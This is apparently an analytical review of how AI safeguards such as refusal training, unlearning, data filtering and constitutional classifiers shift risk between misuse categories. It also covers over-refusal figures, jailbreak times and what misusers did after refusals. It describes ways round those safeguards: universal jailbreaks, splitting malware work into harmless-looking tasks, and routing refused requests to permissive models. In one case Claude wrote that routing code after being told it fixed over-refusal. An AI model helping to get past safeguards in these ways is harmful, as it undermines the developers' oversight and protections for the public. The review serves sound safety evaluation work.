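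Training on many kinds of harmful request seems to reduce unsafe answers with far less over-refusal than training on one. López-Ávila and colleagues compare their results with those of ThinkSafe, a similar method that trained the same model on a broad range of harmful requests. The ThinkSafe model gave an average of 5.6% unsafe answers on the three broad benchmarks and refused only 1.2% of the safe prompts on XSTest. The politics-only model gave just 0.14% unsafe answers but refused 74% of the safe prompts. The two sets of tests may differ in detail, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap in over-refusal. A developer who wants protection against fraud would probably do better to train on fraud than to rely on spillover from another category.

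OpenAI now trains its models to give whatever help is safe and leave out the rest, instead of either answering fully or refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) argues that refusal training is brittle because it emphasises when to refuse over what makes an answer unsafe. OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, fully answered a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks, although the answer could also have helped someone planning harm. The newer approach should reduce over-refusal, but it might carry over less well between harm categories, because the details that make a virology answer dangerous differ from those that make a fraud answer dangerous.

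## Whether defending a model against one risk weakens it against others

Refusal training on one subject often makes a model safer on others, but a defence can also make a model less safe in areas it doesn't target. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng and colleagues, first posted in October 2025 and later revised) makes a good case that defences have side effects. Its method, CrossRiskEval, is the broadest test for them.

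### How CrossRiskEval works

Meng and colleagues score each model on nine measures, three each for safety, fairness and privacy. The safety measures are how toxic the model's answers are, how often it complies with requests for help with illegal acts (which the researchers call misuse), and how often it refuses harmless requests. The fairness measures are how poorly it distinguishes stereotypes from their opposites, how often it agrees with stereotypes, and how often it answers questions that assume they are true. For privacy, the researchers compare the model's judgements with people's, ask it for private information, and try to make it reveal real addresses from the Enron archive, a public collection of company emails.

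Each defence targets one of the three groups, and the researchers looked for changes in the six measures outside that group. They made 18 of the 32 defended models themselves by applying six defences to each of three open models. Other teams had released the remaining 14.

The researchers ran each defended model and its undefended original five times, with the same prompts and random seeds for both. They then calculated

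relative change = (average risk after − average risk before) ÷ average risk before × 100%

If a model complies with 20% of illegal requests before a defence and 25% after it, its misuse risk has risen by 25%. A statistically significant rise counts as a "conflict" and a significant fall as a "synergy".

### Where the rises come from

A small change looks large in relative terms if the risk was already close to zero. The researchers therefore left out comparisons in which the risk started at 0.05 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1, and changed by less than 0.05. Of the remaining 166 comparisons, 128 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about eight, so side effects are common in these models.

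| Models | Target of the defence | Other risks that rose | Other risks that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by the researchers | safety | 9 | 17 |
| Made by the researchers | fairness | 22 | 8 |
| Made by the researchers | privacy | 11 | 12 |
| Released by other teams | all three | 41 | 8 |
| Total | | 83 | 45 |

Increases in other risks outnumber decreases by 38, and models from other teams account for 33 of that difference. In the researchers' own models, the numbers are nearly equal, and safety defences lowered other risks about twice as often as they raised them. A defence against biological weapons would count as a safety defence, so the paper's title is misleading about its likely effect on other risks. There are bad exceptions, such as a released Mistral model that agreed with 49% of stereotypes after a safety defence, up from 19%.

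Some of the falls in risk after safety defences may simply reflect more refusals. After DPO, a common method that trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, the 8-billion-weight Llama model answered 23% of requests for private information, down from 46%. The study doesn't report whether its safety defences also made models refuse more harmless requests, because it includes that measure in the group of risks those defences target.

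Testing a model only with direct requests can also miss a rise in risk. The same Mistral model refused every direct request for private information both before and after its defence, but the success rate of attempts to extract email addresses rose from 34% to 54%.

Two safety defences can affect the same model differently. The original 2-billion-weight Gemma model answered 2.4% of requests for private information. DPO lowered this to 1.6%, while Safe Unlearning, which trains a model to unlearn harmful answers, raised it to 31.2%. The fall is so small that Meng and colleagues' own rule excludes it from the totals, though they present the two changes as opposite effects. The rise is large, but the relative change of about 1,200% makes it sound even larger. The smallest Llama model is a better example of opposite effects. Email extraction succeeded 20.0% of the time on the original, 15.7% after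 DPO and 22.6% after Safe Unlearning.

### Separating the defence from the retraining

In the four cases where the researchers checked for the effect of retraining itself, they used school maths problems.

| Model | Defence | Risk that rose | Change after the defence | Change after maths training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | privacy | misuse | +35.2% | −5.8% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | fairness | poor privacy judgement | +35.7% | +10.1% |
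| Llama, 8 billion weights | fairness | poor privacy judgement | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| Gemma, 2 billion weights | fairness | misuse | +56.3% | +19.9% |

In two of the four cases, maths training lowered the risk. In the other two, it produced roughly a third of the rise that followed the defence, although the paper's raw scores for the Llama case imply about half. Ordinary retraining can therefore explain part of some rises, but it does not fully explain any of these four.

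These checks leave out the cases where they would matter most. All four involve the researchers' own models rather than the released models in which rises were so common, and none involves a safety defence. Maths problems are also only one kind of harmless training, and ordinary conversation might weaken refusals more.

### Neurons that pull two risks in opposite directions

To find a cause inside the model, Meng and colleagues searched in seven cases for neurons, the individual units in a model's layers, whose activity lowers one risk while raising another. They found between 30 and 185 in each case. In the five cases where a risk had risen, restoring these neurons to their original activity in the defended model reversed between 21.5% and 94.8% of the rise. Doing the same with random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

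The researchers then tried to reduce this side effect by freezing the weights attached to these neurons during defence training, so the defence had to work through the rest of the model. On the smallest Llama, the privacy defence had raised misuse from 37% to 50%. With 83 neurons frozen, misuse rose only to 42%, and the defence still met its target. Across five cases, freezing offset between 35% and 196% of the rise, where a figure above 100% means the risk ended up lower than before the defence.

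This is promising, but the search for neurons starts from examples of the other risk, so developers can't use freezing to prevent a side effect that nobody has thought to measure. The search also relies on a rough stand-in for each risk, such as the probability that the model's answer begins with "Sure".

### From broad risks to kinds of misuse

The study puts fraud, hacking and weapons in the same safety group, and it doesn't report how safety defences affect other measures in that group. So it can't show whether defending a model against one kind of misuse affects its vulnerability to another.

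The nearest evidence is a study of how fairness and privacy defences affect misuse. In the researchers' own models, these defences raised misuse in four cases, lowered it in six and hardly changed it in two. In the released models, misuse rose in all six comparisons kept under the study's rule. One model that its developers had edited to reduce bias complied with 92% of illegal requests, up from 69%. Developers who work on a model's fairness should then retest whether it refuses harmful requests.

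The significance test also uses five runs on the same prompts, so it can show that a difference would recur if the same two models answered the same questions again, but not that it would hold for new questions or if the defence were retrained. The runs vary so little that even very small changes pass the test. For example, the larger Llama's error rate on stereotypes fell from 59.0% to 57.9% after Safe Unlearning, and this counted as a synergy. The headline figure of 77% therefore counts detectable changes, many of which may not matter.

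All the models have between 1 billion and 13 billion weights, and results varied even within this range. DPO worsened privacy judgement by 28% on the smaller Llama but improved it by 9% on the larger one. It would be unwise to use either result to predict a defence's side effects on a leading commercial model. The study also excludes filters outside the model, so its results don't apply to safety classifiers.

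### Unlearning and its neighbours

One of the released models, a version of Zephyr-7B, is closer to the case of biological weapons. Its developers used RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous subjects. The side effects were mostly small. Email extraction succeeded 9.8% of the time, up from 9.1%, and agreement with stereotypes rose from 25.3% to 25.6%, but privacy judgement worsened by 14%.

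The study gives no misuse score for that model. But Meng and colleagues also used RMU as a privacy defence on their own three models. Misuse fell by 8% on one and changed by 1% or less on the other two. RMU doesn't seem to weaken refusals in general, at least in small models.

Unlearning does more damage to knowledge close to its target. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "concept bleeding", in which removing hazardous knowledge also damages harmless science because a model represents the two in similar ways. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about virology and chemical synthesis, where dangerous and useful knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure.

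The usual check for side effects can easily miss that a model has become weaker against other risks. Researchers often measure hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test covering biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and look for side effects with MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) uses MMLU in this way. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that redirecting a model's internal activity lowered the model's score on hazardous cybersecurity from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's MMLU score fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%.

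The 0.8-point fall on MMLU could reflect the complete loss of one neighbouring subject, because MMLU averages 57 subjects. If they counted equally and one fell from 60% to 25%, the score expected from guessing, the average would drop by only 0.6 points. MMLU also doesn't test whether a model would help with fraud. A researcher could easily test for effects across some kinds of misuse by unlearning the biology section of WMDP and checking whether scores on its chemistry and cybersecurity sections change.

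### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Data filtering should be more selective than unlearning, because it doesn't require removing anything from a finished model. The UK AI Security Institute described the filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* as working "without side effects", but the paper checked general abilities, which is a weaker test than that phrase suggests.

The institute's researchers and others have since tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences as chatbots learn from text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights from scratch, with and without viral proteins in the training data. One test measured how well each model's predictions matched the ranking of mutations by their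 effects in laboratory measurements.

| Proteins | Gain in correlation from smallest to largest model, unfiltered | The same gain, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

The filtered models got almost all the benefit of greater size on non-viral proteins but only about a third of it on viral ones. This is good evidence that filtering can be selective, though the researchers trained each model only once and used a single design.

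Filtering slightly improved one non-viral ability. The largest filtered model was 0.6 percentage points better at predicting which parts of a folded non-viral protein touch each other. This may be because all the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones spent more steps on the remaining proteins. In principle, a chatbot trained without text on pathogens could become better at fraud in the same way, but probably not by enough to help a fraudster much, because removing 5% of the data allows only about 5% more training on everything else (1/0.95 ≈ 1.05).

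Selective filtering also leaves gaps. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data of a model with 650 million weights, the model performed worse on those families, but its performance on the others changed little. A filter based on a short list of dangerous pathogens would therefore probably leave the model's knowledge of other viruses intact.

Even removing all viruses from the training data had uneven effects. In the largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the drop in ability to predict hidden parts of viral sequences. Predictions about mutations in the influenza family hardly changed. The unfiltered models had been best at retroviruses, so their performance there had further to fall.

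The UK AI Security Institute describes the safeguard as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Retraining on the missing viral proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time. Even training on laboratory data about non-viral mutations, which the filter allows, closed 63% of the largest model's original gap on viral mutations, which suggests that an ability that depends partly on general knowledge can come back without the forbidden data.

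### Removing one hazardous subject and keeping another

Protein models can't write phishing emails, so experiments on them can only test how selective filtering is within biology. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, come closer to testing different kinds of misuse. They trained language models on general text and four specialist subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In their method, GRAM, each specialist subject has its own module, which a developer can switch off after training. They compared GRAM with filtering, which needs a separate model for every combination of subjects.

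They measured performance with a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to do equally well ÷ its full training

A ratio of 1 means the model is as good as an ordinary model trained on everything. At 0.5, it is only as good as the ordinary model was halfway through training.

With GRAM, performance on virology stayed the same whether the other three modules were on or off. This is the most direct test of whether removing one hazardous subject affects performance on another. Filtering gave a similar result. Models that kept virology but lost the other three subjects stayed close to normal on virology at every size from 50 million to 5 billion weights, though the larger models fell further behind on the missing subjects.

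Another method in the same study did have a side effect. It trained a separate add-on for each of four subjects on top of a shared model. The add-ons interfered with one another when all were active, so the model performed better on virology when only the virology add-on was on. Switching off the cybersecurity add-on might therefore slightly improve the model's virology, but only by restoring performance lost to the interference.

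Selective removal also depends on good labels. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data, filtered models had an average compute ratio of 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to lack, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. The filter had missed much of the unlabelled specialist text.

These experiments measure how well models predict specialist text, not how much they would help an attacker. The models also had no refusal training, so the results cover knowledge but not refusals. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) has a similar limitation. It tests the removal of Spanish or Wikipedia's biology articles, using models too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities.

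### How filtering changes later refusal training

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested refusals. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. For some models, they removed from the training data all documents that a classifier had marked as medical. For others, they removed only the medical tokens (words or parts of words) and kept the rest of each document.

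With either kind of filtering, the largest models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Removing tokens slightly lowered scores in biology but had no noticeable effect on subjects further from medicine. The researchers then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones.

The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The choice of filter therefore affected behaviour on subjects far from medicine.

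Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model learns to refuse by distinguishing familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This could make it hard to treat two filtered-out subjects differently. Their filtered models could recognise medical text but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filtered out both pathogens and hacking might have similar trouble teaching the model to refuse one while giving cautious answers about the other. The document-filtered model failed by refusing too much, which would frustrate honest users but wouldn't give a fraudster any extra help.

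## Filters that guard one category and what they leave open

A safety classifier is separate from the main model, so unlike some of the defences that Meng and colleagues tested, it can't damage the model's own refusals. Which kinds of misuse it leaves open depends mostly on the rules its developer writes for it. This section starts with Anthropic's classifiers because the company has published much of what they are meant to block.

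### How developers build a classifier

To build a classifier, Anthropic begins with a list of rules in plain English, which it calls a constitution. In the chemical weapons example in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the harmful list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes naming common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. The harmless list matters as much as the harmful one, because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry would tend to block all chemistry.

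A model without refusal training then writes requests that fit each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translate and rephrase these examples automatically, and disguise some of them with known jailbreaks, so the classifier learns to recognise the same request in many forms. They also add a large pool of harmless requests.

They train two classifiers on this material. One checks the user's request. The other reads the answer while the main model is still writing it, and after each word or part of a word it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful:

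stop the answer if estimated chance of harm > threshold

The developer chooses the threshold. A lower one catches more harmful answers and interrupts more harmless ones.

To test an early version of its filters, Anthropic invited 405 people to get answers to ten forbidden questions about CBRN weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unfiltered model would give, and nobody got more than six in full detail. But this version refused far too many harmless requests. A later version, with rules about chemical weapons only, blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, while the model alone blocked 14%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

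Much of that cost has since disappeared. Perez and Sharma (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that runs a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on what looks suspicious:

average cost = cost of cheap check + share passed on × cost of expensive check

Suppose the first check takes 1% as much compute as writing an answer, the second takes 50%, and 2% of traffic goes on to the second. Checking then takes an average of 1% + 0.02 × 50% = 2%, instead of 50% if the second check ran on everything. Perez and Sharma report a 40-fold reduction in compute compared with their own baseline classifier, and the system refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

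This method isn't specific to weapons. A developer could write rules about fraud and train a classifier the same way, although that classifier might not work as well.

### What Anthropic's filters cover

According to a footnote in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the filters that the company switched on with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 at first covered only biological weapons, and it was still considering whether to extend them to the other CBRN threats (chemical, radiological and nuclear). Without that extension, a request about nerve gas met only the model's ordinary refusal training.

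Anthropic also left out jailbreaks that aren't universal, and single facts that anyone can look up. Experts had told the company that making such a weapon is a long process with many points of failure, so an AI model would add most by helping repeatedly over a long period.

Suppose a filter misses half of all harmful requests. A weapon-maker who needs help with ten separate steps, and gets one try at each, has a 0.5^10 chance of getting all ten answers, or about 0.1%. A fraudster who needs one convincing email has a 50% chance of getting it. The same filter therefore protects far better against the weapon-maker than against the fraudster.

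Real attackers can try again, which weakens the effect. A universal jailbreak removes it, because the same trick then works for all ten steps. This is why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has more filters. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the older chemical and biological classifiers and new ones for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and work that would speed up the development of leading AI models. When a new classifier fires in one of Anthropic's apps, the request goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus, and the user is notified. Companies that build their own products on Fable 5 get a refusal instead, unless they have set up a fallback.

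The cyber filter has two stages. A probe first reads the main model's internal activity, and a separate AI model then examines whatever the probe flags. On one test of hacking ability, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but after an average of 27 turns, so the model had usually done some work by then.

Anthropic has also published what the cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block.

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
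|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, spyware, phishing that delivers malware | block |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, writing exploits | block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | allow many, block a large share |
| Benign | secure coding, installing patches, studying malware | allow |
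| Out of scope | scams without malware, stealing from crypto wallets, cheating in games | leave to other safeguards, if any |

Phishing messages that install malware are in scope, but those that talk someone into transferring money are not. Both can earn a criminal money, so they may be close substitutes. The crime evidence suggests that displacement is largest between close substitutes.

This doesn't mean that Fable 5 will help with scams. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of the out-of-scope activities and that it doesn't consider others harmful, but it doesn't specify which are which. The model's refusal training also covers fraud.

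The system card describes Fable 5 as similar to earlier models overall on misuse and user wellbeing. It also reports that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. Anthropic mostly fixed this by changing its app's system prompt. The new classifiers probably didn't cause the decline, since they don't change the model's weights, and models often get worse at some things from one version to the next while improving at others.

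Staffing is a more plausible way for safeguards in one category to increase harm in another. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards by moving people from other teams, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If some of them had been working on preventing fraud or self-harm, protection in those areas could have weakened. That would be the kind of risk compensation by developers that the PrEP comparison gave reason to look for. However, Anthropic doesn't say what these people had been working on.

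Safeguards on other recent models focus on the same areas. OpenAI designed the safeguards for its GPT-5.6 models around threats in cybersecurity and biology, and reserves the most sensitive abilities in both areas for trusted users. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 again names biology and cybersecurity as the areas that get extra safeguards.

### How long a jailbreak takes in each category

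The UK AI Security Institute's comparison in the first section, where attacks took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other misuse, comes from a single model. Davies attributes the difference to companies' investment in guarding against a small set of requests. He also calls attack time "a pretty rough metric".

People can easily confuse this with another comparison by the UK AI Security Institute that also includes a ten-minute figure. The institute attacked two models released six months apart, both times for biological misuse. Breaking the older model took ten minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. Breaking the newer one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. This is evidence that protection against biological misuse improved, but it provides no evidence about fraud.

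| Test | Biological misuse | Other misuse |
|---|---|---|
| One model, two kinds of misuse | about 5 hours | about 10 minutes |
| Older of two models | 10 minutes | no figure |
| Newer of two models | over 7 hours | no figure |

Finding a side effect would require the missing figures, so that other misuse could be compared across the two models. Suppose other misuse took ten minutes on the newer model. If it had also taken ten minutes on the older one, the difference between categories would be a gap in coverage. If it had taken an hour, the newer model would be weaker against other misuse, and the work on biology would be one possible cause. If it had taken two minutes, some of the protection for biology might have extended to other categories.

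The available figures weakly suggest a coverage gap. An attack on the older model took only ten minutes even in biology, so ten minutes may be roughly what any category takes without special protection. The institute also describes progress outside biology as "much more limited", which suggests that protection there is improving slowly rather than declining. But the comparison mixes different models, possibly from different companies. Attack time is also a poor measure of decline, because an expert who already needs only ten minutes can't get much faster.

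More capable models don't seem to be automatically safer. In a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. That supports Davies's view that the improvement comes from deliberate work, which companies have mostly done on a few categories.

The institute's other explanation is that some categories are easier to defend because they have few legitimate uses. Suppose that among the million requests a company handles each day, 2,000 harmless ones resemble requests for help with a biological weapon, while 200,000 harmless sales pitches, reminders and fundraising letters resemble scams. A strict filter that blocks 10% of the harmless lookalikes in either category would block 200 requests in the first and 20,000 in the second.

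| Category | Harmless lookalikes | Honest requests blocked | Share of all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 2,000 | 200 | 0.02% |
| Fraud | 200,000 | 20,000 | 2% |

A company that will accept blocking 0.05% of its traffic by mistake can use the strict filter for biology but not for fraud. A large gap in jailbreak times could therefore appear even if the company cared equally about both and spent the same on each. The gap probably comes partly from neglect and partly from harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The balance matters because more spending would close the part due to neglect but might do little about the rest.

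Cybersecurity is a hard case on this view, since defenders and attackers do much of the same work. Yet companies have now invested in cyber safeguards too. The institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for those on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

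Six hours is close to the earlier times for biology, which suggests that cyber misuse has moved from the poorly defended group to the well-defended one. The comparison is loose because attackers have also improved. For Fable 5, Anthropic expects its cyber classifiers to hold up for several days against top experts, and it knew of no universal jailbreak as of the end of June 2026. Neither company has published a comparable figure for fraud, so outsiders can't tell whether the gap for fraud has narrowed or grown.

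### Safety margins and what they cost

Developers can also make a filter block more within its category. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. The margin also protects against weak jailbreaks, because a trick that gets a user slightly past the boundary only unlocks something that is probably harmless.

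Fable 5 had a much larger margin than any earlier Claude model, and in biology the margin covered almost the whole subject. Anthropic gives two reasons. Harmful and beneficial biology can look alike; for example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. A precise filter also takes time to develop, and waiting for one would have delayed everyone else's access to the model by weeks or months.

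This choice made the model less useful to scientists. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as wrong answers. The safeguards must have blocked answers to roughly four in ten questions, although nobody would use these exam questions to make a weapon.

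The August 2026 update, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, mainly helps patients, students and doctors. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content but gave no figures, so readers can't tell from the announcement whether reducing fallbacks also reduced safety.

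By contrast, Anthropic made the cyber filter stricter. After a reported bypass led to Fable 5's suspension in June, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which hinders honest programmers. There is no sign that the change affected other kinds of misuse.

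### Measuring both kinds of mistake

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models refuse dangerous requests and how often they answer harmless ones. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio built the test from 542 prompts written by people with PhDs in relevant fields. A model should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user asks, but SecureBio would let it answer 149 of those for verified scientists. The remaining 144 prompts are harmless, but many are close to the boundary because they ask for high-level or commonly known information about subjects such as virology, biosafety and bioweapons.

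The researchers ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models. Refusal rates on hazardous prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. The harmless prompts it refused were mostly close to the boundary with hazardous ones, not ordinary biology questions.

The models that refused hazardous prompts most often also tended to refuse harmless ones most often, but developers have improved one score without worsening the other. The table combines results from Marshall and colleagues with later ones from SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026).

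| Model | Period | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July 2026 | 45.5% → 73.5% | changed by about 2 points or less |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November 2026 | stayed near 99% | 37.3% → 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | early October to early November 2026 | 88.5% → about 80% | rose slightly |

Opus 5.5 still refused 43% of the harmless prompts after its improvement. Most users would be refused less often than that, because everyday questions about health and homework are much further from the boundary than many of BioTIER's prompts. For the same reason, an 85% fall in blocks on real traffic needn't produce a similar improvement on BioTIER.

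Even well-guarded models had gaps within biology. One theme, which the researchers keep secret for safety, accounted for 42 to 45% of the hazardous prompts that the four most cautious models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. Protection also varied among models from the same company. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1% of hazardous prompts.

BioTIER uses direct questions without jailbreaks and doesn't measure how useful an answer would be to an attacker. High scores may therefore overstate protection against someone who hides what they want. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports that systems from four leading developers refused routine scientific requests more often than they refused requests with a hidden biological risk. In *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, LatchBio attributes this to refusals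 being based on the wording of a request rather than the biology behind it.

BioTIER covers only biology, so it can't detect displacement, but its repeated runs would be a good template for a test that could. Between May and July, the share of Gemini's refusals that came from a filter outside the model rose from zero to almost all. Running the same fraud and hacking prompts on Gemini on both dates would have given the before-and-after comparison that the UK institute's figures lack.

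### Narrow or broad protection

Severity is the usual argument for narrow filters. It determines how much displacement a filter can cause and still be worth having:

break-even displacement rate = severity of blocked harm ÷ severity of replacement harm

If a biological attack does as much damage as 10,000 frauds, a narrow filter against such attacks does more good than harm as long as each attack it prevents leads to fewer than 10,000 extra frauds. This is a strong reason to prefer a narrow filter to none, but not a reason to prefer it to a broad one, which would block the attack and some of the frauds too.

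The case against filtering many categories has to rest on the drawbacks of doing so. If twenty filters each wrongly blocked a different 0.05% of traffic, together they would wrongly block about 1%. At the 2025 version's rate of 0.38%, they would block about 8%. Fraud filters would probably have even higher error rates because so much harmless traffic resembles fraud. Each category also needs its own rules, experts and attack testing. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips just to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and few companies could repeat that for twenty categories.

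But common harms also add up. Fraud happens every day, whereas a filter against biological weapons may never face a capable attacker. A coverage gap can also become more harmful without any displacement. If a model is as easy to jailbreak for fraud as its predecessor but much better at writing and running scams, a criminal can do more harm with the same ten minutes of effort.

Judgements of severity also go out of date, so a developer that guards only the category it now considers worst may be late to guard the next one. In May 2025 Anthropic's new classifiers covered only biological weapons. A year later the company considered hacking dangerous enough for the strongest safeguards it had ever applied to a model.

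The most sensible arrangement is probably strict blocking for a few severe categories and lighter monitoring for the rest. First-stage checks that use little compute make it practical to screen all traffic, and the system doesn't have to refuse a flagged request immediately. Anthropic already runs slower, more accurate monitors on stored conversations to find what its biology filters miss. Monitoring stored conversations also suits fraud, where a single persuasive email may be innocent but hundreds of similar ones from one account probably aren't. However, some victims will have received the emails before anyone closes the account.

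## Whether misusers switch category or switch model

When a filter stops a user from getting help with a pathogen, the user can migrate to another model or to another kind of harm, such as fraud. If blocked users switch models, other developers need the same filter, but if they turn to fraud, the first developer needs a better defence against fraud.

The displacement rate can measure switching between categories or between models. The numerator is the rise in other kinds of misuse when measuring category switching, and the rise in the same misuse on models without the filter when measuring model switching. The same filter could have a rate near 0 for category switching and near 1 for model switching.

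### Why switching models should be more common

In the crime studies, displacement was largest where offenders had a close substitute and a motive that outlasted the protection. Another chatbot is a very close substitute for someone with a fixed aim. It accepts the same requests, takes a few minutes to try, and lets the person keep the same plan and expertise. A virologist who switches from pathogens to fraud gives up the original aim and needs victims, a cover story and a way to receive the money, and probably has none of these.

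The argument is weaker for people who mainly want money, since they can get it through card theft, extortion or romance scams. Some already commit more than one kind of crime. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a French-speaking hacker who stole login credentials on a large scale and also ran an online shop for stolen payment cards. If a filter blocked the hacking requests, this person could spend more time on the shop without learning anything new.

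AI models may also make it easier to change category, because they supply skills that a person lacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gave risk scores to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse. Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28). All of these people were already hackers, so the finding is only weak evidence about newcomers. But if skill matters less within hacking, it may also matter less for a fraudster who wants to start hacking.

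### What people did after a refusal or ban

In some of its cases, Anthropic could see what people did after its safeguards hindered them. The table lists seven of the clearest.

| Who | What stopped them | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of an AI platform for life scientists | refusals, then a ban | sent refused requests to other models; returned to Claude within days |
| A bird flu researcher | biology classifiers | worked with older, weaker Claude models |
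| Zhipu, a Chinese AI company | Fable's cyber safeguards | used Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model |
| Alibaba, a Chinese technology company | a ban on nearly 5,000 fake accounts | moved to a second pool of accounts |
| A Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic | a refusal to name real people as militants | attributed the claims to anonymous sources |
| A firm selling election manipulation in Malaysia | refusals | toned down the wording |
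| An Iranian malware developer | refusals of most openly malicious requests | split the work into tasks that looked harmless |

Three of the seven switched models, one switched accounts and three changed how they asked. None switched to a different category of harm, and Anthropic describes no such switch elsewhere in the report. That fits the prediction, but the cases were hand-picked, so they can't show how common each response is.

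The platform for life scientists is the best evidence of model switching. It served dozens of researchers, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Its developers built a fallback to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, the developers came back and added a test that failed if a forbidden biology request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers presented it as a fix for over-refusal.

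The researcher loses nothing by switching this way, because the software redirects requests one at a time and the researcher can keep using Claude for everything else. A study that counted only people who left Claude would miss this switching.

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 because the classifiers blocked this work on stronger models. Anthropic judges that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help, and much less help than a stronger model would have given. A blocked user can therefore move all their work to a weaker model and still lose most of the benefit. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its biology cases meant any harm, so they may not be misusers, but someone who did mean harm could switch models in the same way.

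Zhipu's motive is the clearest. The company was trying to copy the hacking abilities of leading American models through distillation, and it gave up on Fable after that model's safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic reports that Zhipu's employees chose the other two models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Most fraudsters can't compare safeguards as carefully as an AI company can.

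Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models. Their stronger safeguards may have kept misusers on older models, but Fable was also on sale for only about two of the nine months.

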